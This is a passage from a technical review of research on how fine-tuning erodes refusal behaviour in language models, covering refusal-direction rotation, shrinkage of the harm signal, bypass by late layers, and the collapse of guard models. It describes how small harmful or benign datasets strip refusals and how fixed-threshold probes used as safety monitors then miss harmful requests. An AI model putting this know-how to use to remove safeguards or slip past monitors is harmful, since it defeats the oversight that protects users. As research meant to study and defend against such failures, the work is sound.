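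The cosines ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.71 to 0.98 among four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Across all twenty models, the rank correlation between cosine and overall loss was no stronger than 0.3. Overall loss averages four kinds of test, two of which measure general knowledge and the refusal of harmless requests. The table instead gives the loss on the safety tests alone, in percentage points, for the twelve smaller models. A negative loss means the model became safer. The weight change is for one matrix at the same layer, relative to the chat model.

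| Model | Trained for | Cosine | Weight change | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | 0.18 | 18.3% | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | (before chat training) | 0.40 | 18.3% | 17.5 |
| code-instruct | Code | 0.41 | 18.3% | 3.1 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 0.86 | 3.8% | 2.0 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 0.88 | 1.3% | 5.7 |
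| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | 0.98 | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | 0.98 | 2.4% | −6.2 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | 1.00 | 3.4% | 1.9 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Tool use | 0.71 | 0.1% | −18.5 |
| DynaGuard | Checking content for safety | 0.92 | 1.3% | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | 0.97 | 1.9% | 13.5 |
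| hh_harmful | Harmful instruction data | 0.98 | 0.2% | 2.7 |

Among the Llama models, the rank correlation between cosine and safety loss is about −0.83, against −0.45 for the four-part average. This is weak evidence for rotation, because the low cosines probably come from models that never had the chat training. The second model in the table is the base model from which Meta made the chat version. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct are exactly the same distance from the chat model, 18.3%, probably because their makers also started from the base model. If so, their directions did not turn away from the aligned one, because they never had it. The remaining five Llama models have cosines of at least 0.86, and none lost more than 6 points of safety.

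The Qwen models go the other way. Sushi-Coder has a cosine of 0.97 and lost 13.5 points. Its separation between harmful and harmless requests was still 95% of the original, so neither rotation nor shrinkage at that layer accounts for the damage. Qwen3-1.7B-FC turned by about 45 degrees and became 18.5 points safer, apparently by refusing more of everything, since its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 30 points. (With four models, the correlation itself means very little.)

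One larger model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on harmful instruction data, fits the rotation account better. It has a cosine of 0.21 and the largest overall loss of the twenty, but its separation also fell to a fifth of the original. Separation shrank, to varying degrees, in every model in the panel with a cosine below 0.5, so the panel has no clean example of a direction that turned a long way while the separation stayed the same size.

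Some of the scatter comes from how the direction is measured. Changing the layer or the tokens used moved the cosine by about 0.5 in several of the models, with no change in behaviour. Measuring at a fixed layer can also miss the damage. In one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned as a deliberate jailbreak, training changed only layers 48 to 63, so the cosine at layer 28 had to be 1.00. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change the layer and token at which a search finds the direction. The safety scores are noisy too, since they depend on the majority vote of three AI judges, which all agreed on only 22% of the answers.

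### Turning without losing the signal

In the panel's smaller models, the weight changes were no more aligned with the original refusal direction than with a random one. Fine-tuning therefore seems mostly to add components at right angles to the refusal direction, which can rotate the class gap while leaving its projection on the original direction largely intact.

Tsatsos found something similar in a study of probes for harmful requests. He took four base models, which have had no chat training, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. He compared the directions from safe to unsafe prompts in each base model and its successors, using XSTest, a prompt set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can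 I kill a Python process?").

The direction turned at every layer, by 31 to 35 degrees in the reasoning models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet each base model's probe, applied unchanged, worked about as well after fine-tuning as before. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 in the reasoning and chat models. For the four largest turns, AUROC changed by no more than 0.011 in either direction. On a second set of prompts, which were not used to fit the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

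His control directions also turned, so the rotation was not specific to safety. In all four reasoning models, the direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction.

The base models' probes did produce more false positives on the reasoning models. At the default threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. A general shift in scores like this leaves AUROC unchanged but affects any system that uses a fixed threshold, such as a safety monitor.

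Tsatsos did not measure refusals, and he compared base models with their successors, so he did not study an aligned model losing its refusals. He also averaged over the last eight tokens of plain prompts without a chat template, which leaves out the token where refusal signals are usually strongest. His results show that, in models of this kind, a rotation of around 30 degrees can occur without a fixed linear probe losing much of its information. They do not show whether the layers that produce refusals would be as little affected as his probes were.

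### Reading a low cosine

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's two Mistral models behaved very differently after their refusal directions rotated by similar angles, which shows that the angle is a poor guide to behaviour. The same experiments included distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the original model's output on the safety examples instead of training it on the supplied answers.

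Distillation kept the refusal direction closer to the original than training on the answers did, but it improved safety less. On average, distillation brought the attack success rate 5.4 points below the original Mistral's, compared with 51.1 points for training on the answers. However, training on the answers also raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous by 53.4 points, compared with 5.1 for distillation. It makes sense that distillation preserved the direction better, since it also preserved the original model's behaviour, including its readiness to answer many harmful requests. The cosine reflects how much the model has changed, but it is little help in judging whether the change was for better or worse.

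A model may still be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones even when the cosine is low. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, and the models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. New probes fitted on the fine-tuned models still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers.

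If the cosine between the original and fine-tuned refusal directions is well below what estimation noise would produce, the contrast between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests has changed at that layer and token. That is a good reason to re-test any monitor or repair that relies on the original direction. The low cosine is evidence about why refusals weakened only if the projection on the original direction has also fallen and restoring that projection brings refusals back.

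## Shrinkage: do harmful requests project less strongly on the original direction?

When benign fine-tuning weakens a chat model's refusals, harmful requests project less strongly on the original direction at the template's last token. The signal for harm stays as strong as before at the request's last token. The main evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who measured enough models to compare fine-tuning runs that weakened refusals with runs that didn't. Their data leave little doubt that the projection falls, but it is less clear whether it falls because the class gap gets shorter.

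### 138 fine-tuned models, measured at two tokens

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight aligned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families. They used LoRA on five benign datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, which produced 120 models. Three instruction datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, contain general or programming instructions, while GSM8K (maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) each train a narrower task. The researchers also fully fine-tuned two of the eight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on only the instruction datasets, which produced 18 more.

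The instruction datasets weakened refusals the most. Alpaca raised the attack success rate by at least 10 points in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. These counts exclude the one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The narrow tasks mostly left refusals intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised the attack success rate by 23 to 35 points.

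The researchers fitted a linear probe at every layer of each aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions, using 288 new harmful and 288 new harmless requests. They did this at the request's last token and the template's last token. As a check, they also projected the activations on the aligned model's class gap at each token. This gap gives the refusal direction at the template's last token, and at the request's last token it gives the direction that Zhao and colleagues associate with a judgement about harm.

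The table gives median retention for the 84 models whose refusals weakened and the 54 whose refusals did not. The lower rows are controls and variations, discussed later.

| Measurement | Request's last token, weakened | Request's last token, kept | Template's last token, weakened | Template's last token, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-gap direction from the aligned model | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
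| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen probe, XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the request's last token, the frozen probe kept 0.97 to 1.13 times its original separation in all 138 models, and retention there was almost unrelated to how far refusals had weakened. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, yet the probe separated harmful from harmless requests in it as well as in the original model. In models with weakened refusals, a typical request's activation at this token shifted by about half the distance between the aligned model's two class means, but the shift left the separation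 along the probe's direction intact.

At the template's last token, harmful requests drifted towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The change in these models therefore can't be explained by a shift shared by all requests, a possibility that *DataShield*'s plot of harmful prompts could not exclude. With the threshold set on the aligned model, the frozen probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. It still ranked nearly all harmful requests above the harmless ones (AUROC was at least 0.981), so a new threshold would catch most of them again. Cao and colleagues note that *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also found that the ranking stayed good but the threshold failed after harmful fine-tuning.

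### From a gap of 0.53 to a retention of 0.38

In the models with weakened refusals, the shorter distance between the classes' mean scores (0.53 of its aligned value) and the wider spread (1.30 times) combine to give

$$\frac{d'_F}{d'_A} \approx \frac{0.53}{1.30} \approx 0.41 .$$

If the aligned model's class means are 10 apart with a spread of 2, its $d'$ is 5. If fine-tuning reduces the gap to 5.3 and widens the spread to 2.6, $d'$ falls to about 2.04, or 0.41 of its original value. Cao and colleagues report a median retention of 0.38 rather than 0.41 because the median of a ratio need not equal the ratio of two medians.

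Only the smaller distance counts as a weaker projection. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 70% of the lost separation, and the wider spread accounts for the rest. The distance also fell to 0.74 in the models that kept their refusals, but their retention was 0.87, so their scores must usually have become less scattered, partly offsetting the smaller distance. A model can therefore keep its refusals despite a moderate fall in projection.

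The spread grew because fine-tuning moved some harmful requests much further than others. Individual requests can be compared by rescaling the probe's scores so that 0 is the aligned model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful one. In the models with weakened refusals, the harmful requests that a model complied with had a median position of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused and 0.00 for harmless requests. At the request's last token, the harmful requests that a model complied with were still at 0.95.

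Even the refused requests had thus lost more than a third of their distance from the harmless ones. The two groups fall on either side of the halfway point, as they would if later layers triggered a refusal above some threshold in that region, but individual cases are less tidy. After Alpaca training, three requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went three different ways:

- A request for the best tools for scraping email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied.
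- A request about stealing personal information for fraud stayed in place (0.97 before, 0.99 after), and the model gave a stock refusal.
- A request to explain how to culture antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, with a warning instead of its usual refusal.

A request's position in the fine-tuned model separated the requests it complied with from those it refused better than the same request's position in the aligned model did. The median AUROC was 0.70 to 0.96 for positions in the fine-tuned model, depending on the model, and 0.45 to 0.68 for positions in the aligned model, where 0.5 is chance. The requests that got through were therefore mostly not ones that were already borderline in the aligned model. Something about fine-tuning determines which requests move, but Cao and colleagues do not identify what.

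### How closely the weaker signal follows refusals

Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in the attack success rate and retention at the template's last token was −0.87. Among versions of the same model, it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. The table shows that every fine-tuned version with weakened refusals had lower retention than every version of the same model whose refusals were not weakened.

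| Aligned model | Attack success before | Attack success where refusals weakened | Retention where refusals weakened | Retention where refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 54–84% | 0.23–0.26 | (none) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 0.44–0.53 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 41–71% | 0.32–0.41 | (none) |
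| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 0.33–0.37 | 0.42–0.94 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13–36% | 0.35–0.49 | 0.51–0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.41–0.50 | 0.78–0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |

The perfect split depends partly on the 10-point cutoff between "weakened" and "kept". It holds in seven of the eight models with a 5-point cutoff and in six with a 15-point cutoff. The correlation is the better summary because it doesn't depend on a cutoff.

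Retention was lower when fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals, even if the same dataset didn't weaken them in other runs. GSM8K weakened refusals only in OLMo-2-13B, where it produced the lowest retention of any LoRA run (0.20 to 0.23). In four combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning weakened refusals with some random seeds but not others. In all four, the runs that weakened refusals left less separation.

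The same level of retention does not correspond to the same attack success rate in every model, though. One version of Qwen3-8B trained on MedQA retained 0.62 of its separation, and its attack success rate rose by less than a percentage point. One version of Qwen3-32B trained on Dolly retained more, 0.76, but its rate rose by 14 points. Aligned models may differ in what proportion of the signal they can lose before they stop refusing. Retention can be used to rank several fine-tuned versions of one model, with a single pass per request and no generated answers, but a fixed cutoff would not work across all models.

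The two groups of fine-tuned models begin to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, earliest in OLMo-2-13B and latest in Qwen3-32B. In five of the eight models, the difference is visible by the halfway point, well before the last layers turn the activation into a word. Retention is lowest in the last third of the network. Frozen probes applied to what attention and the MLPs add to the residual stream showed the greatest loss in the MLP outputs at the template's last token (retention of 0.37, against 0.48 for attention).

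### A shorter gap or a turned one?

The share of the projection kept equals the gap's relative length times the cosine of the angle it turned, so a share of 0.53 could come from shrinkage, rotation or both. Shrinkage and rotation contributed equally in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model, which kept about the same share. Cao and colleagues report neither the gap's length nor its angle.

Their refitted probes partly answer this question, because they can detect the signal along a new direction. At the template's last token, the frozen probe lost 0.62 of the separation, and refitting recovered 0.29. The signal's move to a new direction therefore accounts for nearly half of the loss, and the other 0.33 is lost to any linear readout.

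"Changed layout" covers more than rotation. A refitted probe can also do better by giving less weight to coordinates where the scores have become noisier, even if the gap between the classes has not rotated. The loss that refitting cannot recover may come from a wider spread as well as a shorter gap. A frozen nonlinear probe kept 0.51, so the linear probe overstates the loss somewhat. Cao and colleagues do not report a refitted nonlinear probe, which might find more of the missing separation.

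Asif and Amiri measured strength and rotation in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a set of several refusal directions instead of one. As fine-tuning raised the model's attack success rate from 7% to 41%, the length of harmful requests' projection on the original set fell to 0.68 of its starting value, and the average cosine between the original set and the re-estimated one fell to 0.69. (They report one minus this cosine, a drift of 0.31.) These figures are for layer 16 of 32. At the other four layers they tested, the projection ratio and the average cosine are also within 0.04 of each other.

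For a single direction, numbers that close would mean that rotation accounts for almost the entire fall in projection and that the signal has barely shortened. That inference is loose here because Asif and Amiri measured harmful requests without subtracting the harmless ones, and because noise in the re-estimated directions would also lower the cosine. Still, the close match is a good reason not to read every fall in projection as shrinkage. The refitted probes point to some real weakening in Cao and colleagues' models, but nobody can tell how much of it is a shorter gap between the classes until someone measures length and angle on the same models.

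### What the controls and other requests add

Some change at the template's last token is unavoidable, because fine-tuning trains the model on the first word of each answer, which the model predicts at that token. Even in the models that kept their refusals, activations there moved by a median of 0.84 times the class gap. The control probe for request length roughly indicates how much this general disturbance affects a readout. The probe retained 0.99 of its separation at the request's last token, but at the template's last token it retained 0.72 in models that kept their refusals and 0.58 in models whose refusals weakened.

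The runs that weakened refusals also changed the activations at the token more overall, which probably explains part of the fall in the refusal signal. The rest of the fall appears to be specific to that signal. Where refusals survived, the harmfulness probe kept more of its separation than the length probe (0.87 against 0.72), but where refusals weakened, it kept much less (0.38 against 0.58). The length probe also ranked the weakened versions below all the others in only two of the eight models.

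One weakness is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, which makes them easier to separate than they should be. Differences in length don't explain the separation, since the result was nearly the same on 202 pairs with equal word counts. On requests from sources the probes were not trained on, AUROC dropped even in the aligned models, to 0.83–0.96 against ordinary harmless requests and 0.67–0.93 against OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. Where fine-tuning weakened refusals, the signal at the request's last token was no longer fully intact on these new sources (median retention 0.84), but the template's last token still lost far more (0.46).

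The contrast is smaller still on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts use similar wording. Median retention at the template's last token was 0.80 where refusals weakened and 0.96 where they didn't, but models varied widely. OLMo-2-13B's separation fell by half. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the LoRA versions with weakened refusals kept slightly more separation than the others (0.94 against 0.91, and 1.01 against 0.96). In those two models, the signal seems to weaken only for some kinds of request.

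Models that reason before answering may follow the same pattern. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, retention at the template's last token was 0.60 to 0.70 after fine-tuning on the instruction datasets and at least 0.80 after fine-tuning on the narrow tasks. Cao and colleagues left this model out of their main results because fine-tuning on the instruction datasets almost stopped it from reasoning, so its answers before and after were not comparable.

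### Does the weaker signal cause the compliance?

Cao and colleagues found that a weaker signal accompanies weaker refusals. They rightly make no causal claim, because they never varied the signal to see whether the model's behavior would change.

This is harder to settle by observation because the signal at the template's last token seems to reflect the model's inclination to refuse more than a judgement about harm, as Zhao and colleagues had found. The aligned models' probes at that token flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from the new sources, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which aligned models tend to refuse. At the request's last token, the probes flagged only 1% to 6% of those harmless requests, and 27% to 51% of the harmful ones. A model that is about to comply should be less inclined to refuse, whatever made it compliant, so correlating this signal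 with refusals partly compares two measurements of the same thing.

The simplest version of this objection is that the probe only detects the word the model is about to write. The depth at which the groups diverge is evidence against this, because in most of the models the signal has already weakened by the middle layers.

The timing also gives some evidence that the weaker signal causes compliance, because the signal weakened before most of the compliance appeared. The researchers took measurements partway through 40 of the LoRA runs. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention at the template's last token had dropped to 0.50 after only 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, the attack success rate had risen by 9 points, compared with 22 points by the end of training. But compliance is all or nothing for each request, while the signal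 is continuous, so the signal could fall a long way before the model's first word changed, even if some other change in the weights caused both.

### Guard models, where the boundary itself collapsed

Some developers screen messages before they reach the chat model, using a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify requests as harmful or harmless. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. They report that in one of them, IBM's Granite Guardian, the refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and the distinction between harmful and harmless requests disappeared from the activations.

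The table shows their results at the last layer and last input token, before and after fine-tuning. The separation score is the distance between the class means divided by the sum of the two classes' spreads, so it behaves much like $d'$.

| Guard model | Refusal rate | Distance between class means | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% → 0% | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 |
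| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% → 15% | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.97 → 1.01 |

Granite Guardian would be an extreme case of shrinkage, in which even a refitted probe finds no separation at that layer. WildGuard's class means moved closer together, but the spread fell by about as much, so the classes remained separable even though refusals dropped. Hossain and colleagues attribute the drop to a fault in the later decision step, which would make it a bypass.

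These results need more caution than Cao and colleagues' do. The refusal rates come from keyword matching on 20 harmful prompts, so each prompt shifts the rate by 5 percentage points. LlamaGuard's refusal rate was 5% before any fine-tuning, and 90% of its answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance, which suggests that the measure does not suit a model built to output labels. The reported distances are also inconsistent. A plot of Granite Guardian's last layer shows the distance falling from 20.39 to 0.04 after fine-tuning. The study's table also shows a collapse, but the size of the recovery differs. When training includes a penalty that limits changes to safety-related activations, the distance is 2.80 in the plot and 11.36 in the table.

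A distance of exactly zero is also suspicious. All of Granite Guardian's answers after fine-tuning counted as neither refusal nor compliance, and Hossain and colleagues describe such outputs as incoherent. The model may have stopped working in general, and a control like the length probe would have shown whether it could still distinguish anything. The training was not unusually harsh, since it used a tenth of the learning rate in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs and about the same number of update steps, although each step covered four times as many examples.

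If the collapse is real, a safety classifier has lost a distinction that chat models keep. Hossain and colleagues propose that this happens because guard models concentrate the distinction in a few directions, which makes them efficient but easy to damage. Their evidence is that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's activations lay within a 32-dimensional "safety subspace". But they built that subspace from the main directions in which activations varied across only 58 distinct prompts, so it would capture much of the movement on those prompts even if the movement had nothing to do with safety. The share also did not consistently match the damage, since it was higher in WildGuard (65%), which kept its separation, than in LlamaGuard (51%), which lost some. A direct test would measure how concentrated the distinction is before fine-tuning and check whether that predicts the damage.

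The difference may be partly due to where the researchers measured. They measured at the last input token, where chat models also lose separation, but not at the request's last token, where the chat models lost none. Granite Guardian might still have separated harmful from harmless requests there.

Another likely reason is the mismatch between the old task and the new one. Alpaca trains a chat model to do roughly what it already did, which is to answer instructions at length, but it trains a guard model to write answers instead of labels, which changes the purpose of the last input token. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a case without that mismatch. Further training on guardrail data lowered a small guard model's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, by an average of only 0.35 points across eight standard benchmarks. This is a much easier test than Alpaca, because the data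 still trained the model to recognise harm. But it suggests that guard models are not fragile under every kind of fine-tuning, and that a developer adapting one should keep labelled harmful and harmless examples in the training data.

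## Bypass: do later layers stop acting on the refusal signal?

Fine-tuning can cause a bypass, in which later layers fail to act on an intact refusal signal. When researchers held the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers fixed and trained the rest on harmful examples, the model stopped refusing, even though the fixed layers passed on the same signal as before. It is less clear whether a bypass happens when every layer is trained. The main study arguing for one after benign fine-tuning relies on an experiment that would have given much the same result if the signal had only weakened, as Cao and colleagues found.

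Some repairs can only help if the later layers still respond to the refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, for example, writes the aligned model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

### A precedent from toxicity training

The idea has a precedent in training that makes a model safer. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, becomes less toxic. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

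$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i^{\top}x)\,v_i,$$

where $k_i$ determines which activations $x$ switch on the vector $v_i$, and $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs. Some of the $v_i$ make insults and swear words more likely.

Lee and colleagues trained the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other. The toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights barely changed, and the toxic vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their original versions. Many small weight changes had added up to an offset in the residual stream, which kept activations out of the range that activates the toxic vectors. Multiplying seven of the $k_i$ by ten widened that range and brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458.

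Lee and colleagues call this a bypass, but the toxic vectors were receiving less input and responding to it in the same way as before. The equivalent for refusal would be a weaker signal at the later layers. A bypass in the stricter sense would require those layers to respond differently to the same signal.

Lee and colleagues also guessed that such a change might occur during ordinary fine-tuning. Preference training usually penalises a model for drifting far from its starting point, which favours small changes spread over many layers. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this penalty, so it may make larger changes concentrated in the late layers. In 2023, Jain and colleagues saw late changes of this kind in models fine-tuned on artificial tasks.

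### Compliance overtakes refusal after 100 benign examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that the damage from benign fine-tuning occurs in the late layers. The researchers gave copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples, which reduced their attack success rates to zero. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca. The table shows attack success rates for Llama.

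| Llama-3.1-8B version | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Attack success still exceeded 52% when the researchers picked the 100 examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training, so the damage did not depend on an unlucky choice of data. Full fine-tuning also lowered the three Llama versions' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 14 to 16 percentage points, while LoRA on 100 examples barely lowered them. The analysis of the model's internals uses full fine-tuning, so its conclusions may not apply to gentler training.

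For that analysis, the researchers compared the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples before and after fine-tuning. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the activation at an intermediate layer into word scores as if it came from the last layer. At the position that produces the first word of the answer, they computed the margin

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(t),$$

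where $z_\ell(t)$ is the score of word $t$ at layer $\ell$, $R$ is a set of refusal words and $C$ a set of compliance words. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead.

In the aligned model, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. A stronger push towards compliance works like the higher threshold in the worked example above, because the same refusal signal is no longer enough to make the model refuse.

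This doesn't show that the signal was the same, though. A refusal word's score could keep rising through the layers even if the projection on the original direction had halved, because the score doesn't measure that projection. Cao and colleagues found that the projection fell by roughly half at the template's last token, and in most of their models the signal had begun to weaken by the middle layers. The fine-tuned Llama may have had both a weaker refusal signal and a stronger competitor.

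#### What the patching can and cannot locate

To find where the switch happens, the researchers copied the aligned model's activation into the fine-tuned model at one layer, at the position that produces the first word. They measured how much of the lost margin came back:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m_F}{m_A - m_F}.$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_F$ are the final margins of the aligned and fine-tuned models, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the final margin after patching at layer $\ell$. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. In the reverse experiment, patching in the fine-tuned model's last-layer activation made the aligned model's margin negative. The researchers conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

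The 96.9% figure is much weaker evidence for this than it looks. The patch replaces a layer's output, and after the last layer the model only rescales that output and converts it into word scores. Copying the aligned model's last-layer output therefore reproduces its first-word scores almost automatically, wherever the damage began.

The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative because they show that restoring an activation in the middle of the network was not enough. But the researchers restored it at only one position, so the later layers could still use information from the fine-tuned model's activations at all the earlier tokens, and that information may have favoured compliance.

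#### Sharpness and recovery

The researchers also measured how sensitive refusal is to small changes in each block of weights. Moving a block's weights a short distance $\alpha$ in the most sensitive direction raises the loss on refusal by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$, where $\lambda$ is the *sharpness*. They estimated $\lambda$ from the gradient of the refusal's log-probability. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of $gg^{\top}$ over examples, where $g$ is that gradient.)

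After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, sharpness in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP rose by a factor of 11.2, while sharpness in the middle layers fell. A comparison model was trained on science questions and then given the same benign fine-tuning. Its last-layer sharpness, measured on correct answers to those questions, rose by a factor of only 1.2.

Some of this difference may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The gradient is close to zero when a model gives the refusal a probability near 1, and it tends to grow as that probability falls. A model that has stopped refusing should therefore look sharper on refusals. The science model still answered 77% of its questions correctly, down from 91%, so its gradients should have grown less. But this doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers, so the result still somewhat supports a change near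 the output.

Ten safety examples were enough to return attack success to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered attack success, without further training. The rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

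The researchers infer that the model's internal representation of harm survived, which agrees with what Cao and colleagues found at the request's last token. But quick recovery doesn't show where the fault was, since a few examples might strengthen a weak signal as easily as reconnect an intact one to later layers. A model may also complete "I'm sorry" as a refusal just because sentences that start that way usually are refusals.

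### An earlier comparison of two attacks

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) had already shown some of this pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either ten harmful examples or the ten "obedient agent" examples from Qi and colleagues. Both versions gave about equally harmful answers, scoring around 4.5 out of 5, but their activations differed.

A probe pointing along the aligned model's class gap separated harmful from harmless requests well from about layer 14, and it worked just as well in the obedient-agent model. In the model trained on harmful examples, it got much worse above layer 19. The obedient-agent model is therefore the better candidate for a bypass, although the probe could still classify well if the gap had shrunk moderately.

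In both models, the last layer's MLP contributed most to the change in the answer's first word. It mainly raised the scores of compliant openings such as "Here" and barely lowered those of refusal words. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports a similar pattern. Attention in layers above 23 also favoured compliant openings.

Refusal prefixes worked less well on Leong and colleagues' models than on models with benign fine-tuning. When they supplied the first 50 tokens of a refusal, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as with no prefix. Both of their datasets were built to make a model comply with harmful requests, so the damage may have extended beyond the first few words.

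### Restoring a middle layer brings refusals back

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* provides the strongest evidence that later layers can still act on the refusal signal after fine-tuning. The researchers used LoRA to train six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful examples. With 100 examples, refusals of AdvBench requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6%.

They first checked whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Frozen probes mostly still ranked the two correctly, with AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995, but with their old thresholds, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 combinations of model, layer and random seed. Guessing would score 50%. The further the average score had moved, the worse the old threshold performed (rank correlation −0.80). Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts helped in many cases but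 made some worse.

Although the ranking survives fine-tuning, a good probe score afterward is poor evidence for a bypass, because much of the separation between requests exists before a model learns to refuse. New probes fitted on three base models, which had no chat training, separated the same requests almost as well as probes fitted on their chat versions (AUROC of 0.91–0.94 against 0.95–0.98). A classifier that used only which words a request contained reached about 0.84.

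The patching experiment is a more direct test. The researchers ran the aligned and fine-tuned models side by side and, at every token of the prompt and answer, replaced the fine-tuned model's entire state at one layer with the aligned model's. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, but patching at layer 15 raised the refusal rate to 77–91%, close to the aligned model's 92–96%.

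The training had also changed the layers above 15, but they still produced refusals when given the aligned model's state. The loss of refusals in this model must therefore have depended on changes at or below layer 15, possibly together with changes higher up.

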